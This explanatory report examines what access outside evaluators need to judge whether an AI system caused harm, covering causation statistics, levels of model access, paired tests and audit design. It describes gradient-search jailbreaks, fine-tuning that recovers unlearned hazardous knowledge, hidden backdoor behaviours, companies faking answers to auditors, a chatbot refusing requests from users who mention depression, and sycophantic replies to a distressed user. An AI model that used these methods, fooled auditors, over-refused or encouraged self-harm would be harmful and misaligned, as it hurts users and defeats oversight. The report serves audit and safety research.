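# What access external evaluators need to assess an AI system's causal role in harm

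## What it means for an AI system to cause harm, and the four kinds of access

An external evaluator is a person or body outside an AI developer that tests, audits or investigates the developer's systems. Some evaluators work under contract to the developer, while others, such as regulators, journalists and non-profit groups, do not. Their access determines what they can find out. They may only be able to send the system questions and read its answers, or they may also be able to examine the model's internals, read the records of how the developer built it, or see what the system did on a particular day.

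An audit normally checks a system against criteria fixed beforehand. An investigation after a harm must determine whether the system caused the harm. Lawyers, statisticians and epidemiologists developed most of the concepts for this in disputes over drugs, cigarettes and asbestos, and those concepts apply to AI systems with few changes.

### Three questions about one case

In a hypothetical case, a man with a history of depression talks to a chatbot nearly every night for eight months. His messages grow darker. The chatbot keeps the conversation going, often agrees with him, and rarely suggests that he speak to anyone else. One night, after a long exchange, he injures himself badly.

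Similar cases are already in court. A mother's lawsuit alleges that the design of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Other families' lawsuits in a San Francisco court are testing whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October, though not all of them concern injuries of this kind.

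Someone who asks whether the chatbot caused the man's injury could be asking any of three questions. The first is about general causation, or whether the chatbot raises the rate of self-harm among heavy users. The second is about specific causation, or whether it contributed to this man's injury on this night. The third is about the design cause, or which choice about training, data, configuration or deployment made the chatbot respond to him as it did.

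The first two terms come from injury litigation. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of a manual on scientific evidence for US judges, distinguish whether an agent can cause a disease from whether it did so in a particular person. In one of their examples, Doll and Hill found in the 1950s that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. This helped to show that smoking can cause lung cancer, which is general causation, but not that it caused any one smoker's death. Green and colleagues consider inferring the cause of an individual's disease from group studies to be beyond the limits of epidemiology. Courts make that inference anyway because they must decide individual cases.

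The difficulty is one of logic as well as data. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) illustrates it with the example of Ann, who has a headache and wonders whether aspirin would help. A good clinical trial is enough to answer that question. But if Ann takes the aspirin and her headache goes away, we can only tell whether the aspirin was the cause by knowing what would have happened to her without it, which nobody can observe. Dawid and colleagues accept that a question of this second type "simply might not have a well-determined answer", though data can still narrow the range of possible answers.

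Answering one of the three questions doesn't settle the others. The chatbot might double the rate of self-harm among its users and have played no part in this man's injury, because he would have hurt himself anyway. Or it might leave the overall rate unchanged, because it talks as many people out of self-harm as it pushes towards it, and still have caused his injury. An evaluator could also show that the chatbot's replies caused him to hurt himself without knowing whether those replies resulted from training that rewarded agreeable answers, standing instructions from the company running the service, or someone switching off a filter.

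*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes a case at Facebook in which outsiders eventually identified a design choice as a cause of harm. Around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts in Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. Until then, people outside the company could see that the feed was full of angry posts, but they didn't know how much weight the formula gave emoji reactions.

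### Why one injury can have several causes

A counterfactual cause, which lawyers call a but-for cause, is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) stresses that such a factor is necessary for the outcome but need not be sufficient, so one harm can have several counterfactual causes. Drinking contaminated water, for instance, does not give a person cholera unless other conditions are also met.

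We can easily imagine four contributing factors in the man's case. Without his depression, the same conversation might only have bored him. If the deployer (the company offering the chatbot to the public) had capped sessions at an hour, he would have gone to bed. If the model had answered his last messages differently, he would have put the phone down. If the safeguard that should detect talk of self-harm had worked, he would have seen a helpline number and rung it. All four statements can be true together, which would make each factor a but-for cause. We therefore shouldn't expect their shares to add up to 100%, and a developer who proves that the user's illness was necessary for the harm has not shown that the chatbot was unnecessary. Real complaints also combine several causes. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* summarises a suit that names the user's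 bipolar disorder, the chatbot's encouragement and a lack of safeguards in one causal chain.

The test has a well-known weakness. Suppose an online forum was also urging the man on that night, and either the forum or the chatbot would have been enough to cause the injury. If only one of them had been absent, the injury would still have happened, so neither is a cause under the but-for test, which can hardly be right.

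The phrase "without the chatbot" is also ambiguous. It could mean no chatbot at all, a competitor's chatbot, or the same chatbot with a working safeguard. Höfler borrows an example that shows how much the choice of comparison can change the answer. A lifelong heavy smoker dies of lung cancer at 54, and how long he would have lived otherwise depends on what would have prevented that death. He would probably have lived a good deal longer if he had never smoked, since his risk of heart disease would also have been lower, but perhaps not much longer if chemotherapy had cured the tumour.

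The choice of comparison is sometimes a matter of policy. When public authorities sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers, the companies could have replied that smokers die early and so save health services money. Dawid and colleagues note that courts have usually refused to hear that defence. The courts instead compare the real world with one in which people live exactly as long but in better health.

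The choice of comparison also determines what an evaluator can test. Nobody can rerun the man's eight months without a chatbot. But in what is called incident reconstruction, an evaluator with the right access can rerun his last conversation on the same version of the system, with the safeguard switched on, and see what the chatbot would have replied. How the man would have reacted to a different reply remains a matter of judgement, whatever access the evaluator has. This uncertainty is much smaller when the system did the damage directly, as when an AI agent breaks into a server.

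An evaluator also doesn't have to understand a model's inner workings to show that the model was a cause. Höfler points out that one can establish a causal effect without knowing its mechanism, although knowing the mechanism makes the conclusion easier to believe.

### From harm rates to a probability

Suppose that 5 in every 10,000 heavy users of the chatbot injure themselves in a year, against 2 in every 10,000 otherwise similar people who do not use it. The risk ratio, RR, is the harm rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed: 5/2, or 2.5. The usual formula for the probability that the exposure caused a given exposed person's harm is

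probability of causation = 1 − 1/RR

which here gives 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6, or 60%.

Going by the non-users, two of the five injured users would have been harmed anyway, which leaves three extra cases. If all we know about the man is that he is one of the five, there is a 60% chance that his is one of the extra cases.

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) define the quantity we want as the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both occurred. They show that the formula gives this probability only under two assumptions.

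One assumption is that there is no confounding, meaning that nothing else drives both the exposure and the harm. This is hard to satisfy for chatbots, because depressed people may well be more likely to talk to a chatbot at three in the morning, and more likely to hurt themselves with or without it. Suppose the heavy users would have had 4 cases per 10,000 without the chatbot, instead of the 2 seen among non-users. Then only one of the five cases is extra, and the probability drops from 60% to 20%. Tian and Pearl give a correction for this, but it requires an estimate of how often harm would occur if nobody were exposed, and the best source for that is an experiment. Researchers are not allowed to deliberately expose people to something they suspect is harmful, so outside drug trials, epidemiologists mostly have to observe, as the National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure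 Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains. A developer can get closer to a real experiment by releasing a new version to a random half of its users, but an outsider can do this only if the developer cooperates.

The other assumption is that the exposure never prevents the harm. That is plausible for asbestos. It is much less plausible for a chatbot, which may keep some lonely people going through a bad night. If it does, the same two harm rates fit several different stories, worked out here for 10,000 heavy users:

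| Users the chatbot saved from harm | Injured users who would have come to harm anyway | Injured users who came to harm only because of the chatbot | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 100% |

Every row has five injuries with the chatbot and two without it, so harm rates alone, however precise, cannot show which row is correct. When the no-prevention assumption fails, the true figure can be anywhere from 60% to 100%. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) gives the same range for a worked case with the same ratio, 30 deaths against 12. The upper bound is below 100% only for outcomes so common that the exposed and unexposed rates add up to more than 100%, which no one expects of self-harm.

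Some US courts reason that a risk ratio above 2 puts the probability of causation above 50%, and so allow a jury to find that the exposure more likely than not caused the plaintiff's disease. This reasoning is sound if there is no confounding. But a ratio below 2 does not show that the exposure probably did not cause the disease. With 5 cases against 4, the ratio is 1.25, and the probability of causation is at least 20% but could be as high as 100%. A developer who argued from this ratio that its chatbot probably did not cause the injury would be making a mistake that Dawid and colleagues warn against.

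Three further cautions apply to the 60%, and for AI systems the last of them may matter most.

When a study records few injuries, chance alone can produce a large difference between groups. A study with 10,000 people in each group would contain seven injuries in all, and even if the chatbot made no difference, five or more of the seven would be among the users about 23% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about 60,000 people in each group.

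As Höfler explains, the formula understates the chatbot's role if the chatbot brings forward injuries that would have happened later anyway, since courts generally count hastening a harm as causing it.

The man may not be average. Green and colleagues cite an example in which a ratio of 1.5 across a population consists of a fivefold risk in a tenth of the people and a 1.1-fold risk in everyone else. The formula then gives a probability of causation of 33% for the average person, 80% for a member of the vulnerable tenth, and 9% for anyone else. Finding out which group the man belongs to would help more in deciding his case than doubling the size of the study. That takes information about him and his conversations, which a population study does not contain.

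### What an evaluator can hold

The evidence an evaluator can gather on any of this depends on access, and most of the debate about access uses terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-, grey- and white-box access in line with that field and adds a fourth category, outside-the-box access. Its definitions use some technical terms. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. Gradients measure how the result would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a small set of new examples.

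| Kind of access | What the evaluator holds | What that allows in the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs of their own choosing and read the outputs | Send messages like the man's and read the replies |
| Grey-box | The same, plus limited internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words or some activations | See how close the model came to a different reply |
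| White-box | The full model: weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune | Look for an internal trace of the user's distress, alter it, and see whether the reply changes |
| Outside-the-box | Information about development and deployment: methods, source code, documentation, training settings, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Check whether the developer's own tests had turned up this behaviour before release |

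Grey-box access varies in degree. It includes access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that some models write before they answer, when the developer hides that text from ordinary users. The text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, though. Casper and colleagues place de facto white-box access at the end of the grey-box range closest to white-box access. It lets an evaluator run any analysis on the model but not copy the weights. Their example of a step in that direction is the interface through which OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 while the model stayed on OpenAI's servers. An evaluator can therefore fine-tune a model without having a copy of it, even though they list fine-tuning as a white-box technique.

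Each level of access from black-box to white-box includes the one before it, but outside-the-box access is separate. An evaluator can have all of a model's weights without knowing what data went into it, or read the entire development file without being able to query the system. This matters for causal work because a design cause lies in decisions people made, and any record of those decisions is outside the weights.

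Cen and Alur divide access slightly differently, by its object: the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture, without the weights) and the trained model. For the trained model, they rank black-box access lowest and access to the weights highest, with output probabilities and fine-tuning in between. Their use of "white-box" covers the source code and training procedure along with the weights, but typically not the training data. Casper and colleagues would class the code and the procedure as outside-the-box access. The difference matters in contracts, because a promise of "white-box access" would entitle an evaluator to the training code under Cen and Alur's definition but not under Casper and colleagues' definition.

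A log is a stored record of a system's inputs, outputs, reasoning text and actions, with times and version identifiers. Casper and colleagues do not list logs by name, but logs fit under deployment details, which puts them in outside-the-box access along with training data. Training data helps evaluators examine the design cause, which is why the model tends to agree with despairing users. To assess specific causation, they need logs, which record what the man typed, what the chatbot replied, which version was running, and whether the safeguard fired. An evaluator who receives a full set of training documents but no logs has a great deal of outside-the-box access and still cannot say what happened that night.

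Researchers disagree about how much access an evaluator needs. Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum for any meaningful audit and think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, whereas Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous scrutiny requires white-box and outside-the-box access. Others prioritize records, either of how the developer built the system or of what the system did. These disagreements depend on whether anyone can trust records that the developer keeps, who controls the data, whether developers can grant deep access without leaks, and what courts and regulators can achieve when a developer refuses it.

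## The case for testing from outside

The man who talked to a chatbot for eight months saw its replies, and everything else about the system, including its weights and training data, could affect him only by changing those replies. An evaluator who wants to know what the chatbot does to people like him can therefore start with the replies, and black-box access is enough to collect them.

Outside access is also enough to compare what happens with and without a suspected cause, which nobody can do for a person who has already taken an aspirin. An evaluator can send a chatbot a message, open a fresh conversation, send the same message with one sentence changed, and compare the replies. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the evaluator has to repeat each version many times. Any difference that persists must come from the changed sentence.

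Some developers favor testing from outside. When Google lobbied the European Union over its draft AI Act in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues, who quote the remark, call it unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur make a more careful case for outside testing.

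### Audits as hypothesis tests

Cen and Alur point out that two models can differ in accuracy, fairness and almost anything else even if they share training data, an architecture or a training procedure. Someone who reads the training data or the code may therefore spot warning signs but can't tell how the finished model behaves. That requires access to the model itself, and black-box access is the weakest form of such access. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts.

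Their other reasons are practical. Black-box access exposes few trade secrets. It lets an evaluator try situations that haven't arisen yet, including before release. The same test works on different systems and still works after a developer changes the architecture. It is also easy to repeat, whereas testing a firm's human recruiters would require gathering them all in one place and asking them to score applications.

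Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much evidence, and so how much further access, it needs. The evaluator picks a quantity, g, that is zero or less if the system complies with a rule and positive if it does not. Suppose a rule allows a chatbot to encourage self-harm in at most 1% of its replies to despairing messages. Then g is the chatbot's true rate of such replies minus 1%. The evaluator can't observe the true rate, but can collect a sample of replies and calculate how surprising that sample would be if the chatbot complied.

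Suppose the evaluator collects 1,000 replies, presumes that the chatbot complies with a limit of 1% harmful replies, and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly failing a compliant chatbot. A chatbot exactly at the limit would give ten harmful replies on average, and 16 or more slightly less than 5% of the time. The evaluator should therefore fail any chatbot that gives 16 or more. A chatbot whose true rate of harmful replies is 2% would fail about 85% of the time.

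The evaluator could instead presume that the chatbot breaks the rule and require evidence that it doesn't. With the same 5% risk of error, the chatbot would then pass only if it gave at most 4 harmful replies. If the count is between 5 and 15, the verdict depends entirely on which presumption the evaluator chose.

The presumption also affects what companies are willing to share. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor check their automated hiring tools for bias every year. The city's rules require enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant", but they don't specify which presumption applies. An employer does best to share as little data as possible if auditors presume compliance, since a small sample will rarely overturn that presumption, but needs the data to pass if they presume a violation. Cen and Alur also point out that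 a statistically significant result can only be evidence against the presumption, so auditors who presume compliance can never make a statistically significant finding that the tool complies.

They see no clear need for more than black-box access under this law, because it concerns the rates at which a tool selects people. They accept that other questions require more access. Black-box tests don't reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and a test of rates may not show whether a model behaved unreasonably in a particular case, which a court hearing the injured man's claim would have to decide.

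### A paired-input test

The presumption can also be a causal one, namely that some feature of the input makes no difference. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a chatbot is more likely to refuse ordinary requests, such as help with a letter to a landlord, from people who mention a history of depression. The evaluator writes 1,000 requests in two versions. They are identical except that the user mentions depression in version A and a broken wrist in version B, so that both versions contain a medical detail of about the same length. The evaluator then sends all 2,000 messages in separate conversations, with these results:

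| | Chatbot refused B | Chatbot answered B |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot refused A** | 130 pairs | 70 pairs |
| **Chatbot answered A** | 30 pairs | 770 pairs |

The chatbot refused version A 200 times and version B 160 times, a gap of 4 percentage points. In 900 pairs it treated both versions alike, and those pairs favour neither side. If mentioning depression made no difference, the other 100 pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far they depart from an even split:

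(70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16

By chance alone, this statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in 20 and reach 16 less than one time in 10,000, so the evaluator can be confident that mentioning depression, rather than a broken wrist, causes refusals. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 2 to 6 points.

Pairing the requests makes the test much more sensitive. If the evaluator had sent 1,000 requests that mentioned depression and 1,000 unrelated requests that mentioned a broken wrist, the same refusal rates of 20% and 16% would have given a statistic of only about 5.4.

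The test establishes the average effect of mentioning depression. It doesn't show that the mention caused 70 refusals and prevented 30, because the chatbot's replies are partly random and some pairs would have had different outcomes even if both versions had been identical. To learn whether the mention made the difference for a particular request, the evaluator has to send both versions of that request many times.

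The test also doesn't show which part of the system is responsible. The model may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may block messages that contain certain words. Casper and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of black-box access, because an evaluator who sees only the final output can't study a filter separately from the model.

### Experiments on users

Paired inputs show how a message changes the chatbot's reply, but measuring how the reply changes a person takes an experiment on people. Outsiders can seldom run one without the company's help. Researchers who study social media have found some ways to work without such help.

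*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hostile political posts make Americans dislike the other party more. The researchers did this without access to the ranking algorithm of X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared on the screen. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and the extension changed their position in the feed.

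The trial ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of normal use and then seven of reordering, and 1,256 people completed it. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts down the feed for a random half of the participants. In a parallel experiment with other participants, it added hostile posts for a random half. Everyone else kept their normal feeds. In their 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues report that, compared with people with normal feeds, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). They equate each effect to about three years of change in American partisan hostility.

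This is good evidence of general causation. The trial assigned feeds at random, the two experiments had opposite effects, as expected, and about three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. But the effects are small, and both intervals only just exclude zero. The participants were partisan desktop users with at least some politics in their feeds, and the final survey came the day after the trial, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted. The trial also measured the effect of reordering the feed, so it doesn't show whether X's own algorithm makes people more hostile than they would be without it.

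Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, came closer to that question, again without X's cooperation. X let people choose between a feed ranked by its algorithm and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 users to stay on a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks. Neither feed had a significant effect on hostility between parties. But among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on several issues, and were, for example, 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Among the 3,759 who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect.

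Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. An evaluator who tested only the effect of switching it off would have wrongly concluded that it had no influence on opinions. The injured man's case has the same difficulty, because taking the chatbot away after eight months is not the same as his never having had it.

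*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks under one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. They then measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these, although the paper's first version, in March 2025, had reported some differences. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in.

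The last result may only mean that lonely people use chatbots more, because the trial didn't randomly assign how much people used the chatbot. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbots in general do harm. A later study of college students compared chatbots with people. According to 404 Media, only texting with another person, even a random one, had a significant effect on loneliness. That suggests chatbots don't cure loneliness, but it doesn't show that they cause it.

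A trial this small also could not show anything about self-harm, because at the rate assumed earlier for heavy users, we would expect one injury in about 26 such trials.

### Rare failures and changed systems

Paired tests have a similar difficulty with rare events. Suppose an evaluator sends n messages and gets no harmful replies. If the chatbot's true rate of harmful replies is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than roughly 3/n. After 1,000 harmless replies, the true rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, a chatbot that receives a million despairing messages a week would send 3,000 harmful replies. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the evaluator would need 300,000 replies with none harmful.

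Even this limit applies only if the test messages resemble the ones people actually send. Evaluators can learn little from single-message tests about what a chatbot will do after eight months of conversation. Casper and colleagues add that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. They report that black-box methods are unreliable at finding jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour.

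After an injury, the search is narrower because the family may have a transcript of the harmful conversation. Replaying it still might not reproduce the harmful reply. If the model gave that reply only one time in 500 at that point in the conversation, an evaluator who replayed the conversation 100 times would have an 82% chance of never seeing the reply.

The evaluator also needs the version of the system that was running when the harm occurred. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model too flattering. An evaluator who tested ChatGPT in May on behalf of someone harmed while the update was live would have been testing a different system. A system can also change in the middle of a study. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites research on Facebook and political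 polarisation in 2020, during which the algorithm changed without notice. Testing the current version therefore doesn't by itself show whether an earlier version was at fault.

### When the company can recognise the test

Cen and Alur write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", whereas human recruiters can misreport their preferences. That assumes the answers come unaltered from the system that users get. But the evaluator reaches the model through the company, which can change the answers or substitute another model. Cen and Alur acknowledge this at the end of their paper, listing protection against manipulation as a concern for future work.

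Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report about the Ad Library, Meta's search tool for advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were using to look for scam advertisements. It then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that turned up. As a result, the regulators saw fewer scam advertisements than they otherwise would have, and Meta avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

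A company may need to change very few answers to pass a statistical audit. Godinot and colleagues consider an audit that compares how often a system approves members of two groups. Each changed answer moves the gap between the two approval rates by at most 1 divided by the size of the smaller group. With 200 people in each group, that is half a percentage point. A company that exceeds the permitted gap by one percentage point can therefore pass by changing two answers out of 400.

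The evaluator can try to catch this by planting questions whose true answers they already know, perhaps from having asked them through an ordinary account. If the company can't tell which questions these are, and changes two answers out of 400, the chance of catching it with k planted questions is

1 − (1 − 2/400)ᵏ

This is about 10% with 20 planted questions and 39% with 100.

Without such outside knowledge, the evaluator can't detect the deception. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves this for an evaluator who has only an interface that the company built for audits. The company knows the questions and the pass mark, so it can return a set of answers that a fair system might have given. Asking more questions through the same interface doesn't help, because the company can fake those answers in the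 same way.

Their remedy is a second source that the company can't tailor to the evaluator, such as the website that ordinary users see. The two sources needn't match perfectly. In a simulation, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained a model to predict who earns over $50,000. The model gave women positive predictions at 24% of the rate for men, below the required 80%. The simulated company passed the audit by changing about a third of the negative predictions for women to positive on the audit interface. The evaluator checked 127 of 750 queries against the public interface, using first names to guess people's sex with 94% accuracy. It detected the manipulation 70% of the time. The evaluator must measure the accuracy of its guesses independently, because a company that supplied the figure could pass off its false answers as guessing errors.

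Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite researchers who found that TikTok's official research interface and its public one did not match during the 2024 European elections. A mismatch can result from a fault in the research interface, so it doesn't prove deceit.

Other defences rely on what the evaluator knows or can conceal. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) examines an evaluator who already has a good idea of what honest answers would look like. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a company that can't change an answer once it has given it. An evaluator who knows what family of models the company uses can rule out every model in that family that doesn't fit the answers so far. This helps much less if the family is flexible enough to fit almost any set of answers, as with large neural networks.

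Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit questions inside a much larger set. The company has to answer all of them, and the evaluator uses cryptography to retrieve a selection of the answers without revealing which ones. A company that wants to be sure of passing then has to falsify many more answers, and is more likely to get caught. This method and most cryptographic proofs of which model produced an answer only work if a regulator can make the company take part.

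A company that can't tell evaluators from ordinary users can only improve the answers evaluators get by improving everyone's. Covert testing is therefore one of the main advantages of black-box access, and an evaluator who gives up an ordinary account for a special audit interface may be worse off.

### What the COMPAS scores could not settle

Even honest outputs from the right version may not reveal why a system treats people differently. The best-known dispute over this concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

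Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both statements can be true. If one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending, an imperfect score that means the same thing for both groups will generally produce more false alarms in that group. So the disparity was real, but it didn't show that the program gave different scores to defendants who differed only in race.

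ProPublica used a statistical model to adjust for age, sex, criminal history and later offending, and found that black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. This suggested that race, or something closely tied to it, was raising their scores.

Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker disagreed with ProPublica's analysis in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020). They partly reconstructed COMPAS from the same kind of data and found that scores seemed to fall with age along a curve, not in the straight line that the company's description implied. ProPublica's model relied on assumptions about age that didn't fit this curve. Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so a model that handles age badly can make an effect of age look like an effect of race. After subtracting their estimate of the age effect,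 Rudin and colleagues found that the scores did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

Neither side could run COMPAS on inputs of their choosing. They had only the scores it had given to real defendants, which is less than black-box access. With black-box access, an evaluator could have entered the same questionnaire at twenty different ages and seen in an afternoon how the score changed. A paired test on race would have been impossible, because race is not among the program's questions. Any racial disparity has to arise through other answers, such as the number of previous arrests. An evaluator could measure how much each of those answers changes the score, but could not learn why the designers chose them or whether they knew what the effect on black defendants would be. Rudin and colleagues thought the argument over fairness was stagnating, and that the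 more basic problem was the courts' use of a formula nobody outside the company could read.

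## The case for access to model weights

A chatbot's weights are useful to an evaluator mainly for the experiments they make possible. An evaluator who has them can stop the model partway through a calculation, change something inside it, and see what it does next. If Northpointe had published the COMPAS formula, a statistician could have read off the effect of age, but a chatbot's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a reply directly off them.

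Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need access to model weights. They survey other researchers' experiments rather than reporting their own. Besides the difficulties with rare failures and hidden filters, they raise two objections to black-box testing about causation.

One objection to black-box testing is that the explanations it produces are often wrong. Many methods explain a decision by altering the input and watching the output, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that these often fail to identify the features that caused the decision. Asking a language model to explain its decision doesn't help much either, because its account tends not to match how it reached the decision. The other objection is that black-box tests don't help developers much in fixing the model. A developer who knows only which replies were bad can train the model on those examples, but this may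 leave the underlying fault in place.

A well-designed paired test does identify the effect of a changed sentence, so the first objection applies to the next step, which is working out what in the sentence caused that effect. The chatbot that refused more requests from people who mentioned depression may have been reacting to depression in particular, to any sign that a user is vulnerable, or to words that often appear near discussions of suicide. An evaluator can test some of these possibilities with more paired messages, but has to think of each one first.

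### Searching with gradients

An evaluator with the weights can search for failures much more efficiently. They first choose a quantity to increase, such as the probability that a chatbot's reply begins by endorsing a dangerous plan. They then compute the gradient, which measures how that probability would respond to a small change in each part of the input. If the input is an image, they can adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the probability, recalculate the gradient, and repeat.

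Text is harder because there is nothing halfway between two words. Suppose the evaluator wants to find 20 word fragments that trigger the failure when added to a message, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings, far too many to try. But there are only two million ways to replace one fragment in the current string, and a single gradient calculation roughly estimates the effect of each. The evaluator tests the few hundred most promising replacements, keeps the best, and repeats the process with the new string. An evaluator with only black-box access would have to send two million messages to rank the same replacements.

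Outsiders can sometimes use gradient search to attack a model without access to its weights. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running the search on an openly available model and then trying the results on the closed ones.

The method has a serious weakness for assessing cause, because the strings it finds often look like gibberish that a distressed man would not type. They show that the model can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary use or whether it failed in his case.

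### Fine-tuning to reveal hidden abilities

Developers often train a model to refuse certain requests or to forget dangerous knowledge. If the model then fails a test of that knowledge, the knowledge may be gone, or the model may still have it without showing it. A short period of further training can help evaluators tell which is the case.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) assembled 65 versions of a small Llama model trained with eight methods to forget hazardous biology. They tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering with the model itself. Before this training, the model answered 70% of the test questions correctly. One of the more successful methods cut this to 24%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised it to 38%, and the best tampering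 attack raised it to 71%.

On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. It needed no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples, which is very little material from which to learn a field of biology, so most of the knowledge had almost certainly stayed in the weights. When the UK AI Security Institute supplied prompt attacks that most of the researchers had not seen, fine-tuning still matched or beat them on 60 of the 65 versions.

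Fine-tuning a model is useful if its developer defends itself by saying that it had removed a dangerous ability before release. But users did not use the fine-tuned version, so showing that a model could be made to explain something after 16 training steps doesn't show that the released model explained it to anyone.

Fine-tuning may also help evaluators find behaviour they don't know to look for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples brought out hidden behaviours, even though the examples did not closely resemble those behaviours and the researchers did not use the trigger. The method has not yet been compared with other auditing tools.

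### Replacing part of a model's internal state

Activation patching comes closest to a direct test of cause inside a model. The evaluator replaces some of the model's activations with those from a different run and measures how the output changes.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the technique with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find which parts of the model deal with the landmark, a researcher runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the Colosseum sentence again, replacing the activations at one point in the calculation with those saved from the Louvre sentence. If the model becomes more likely to answer "Paris", the replaced activations carried information about the landmark. Repeating this at different points shows where that information affects the answer.

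A toy chatbot shows why this is a causal test and reading activations is not. Suppose the chatbot has two internal numbers, A and B, which are both 1 if the user's message expresses despair and 0 if it doesn't. The chatbot calculates 4B − 2, without using A, and agrees with the user if the result is positive or disagrees if it is negative.

| Run | A | B | 4B − 2 | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Despairing message | 1 | 1 | 2 | Agrees |
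| Neutral message | 0 | 0 | −2 | Disagrees |
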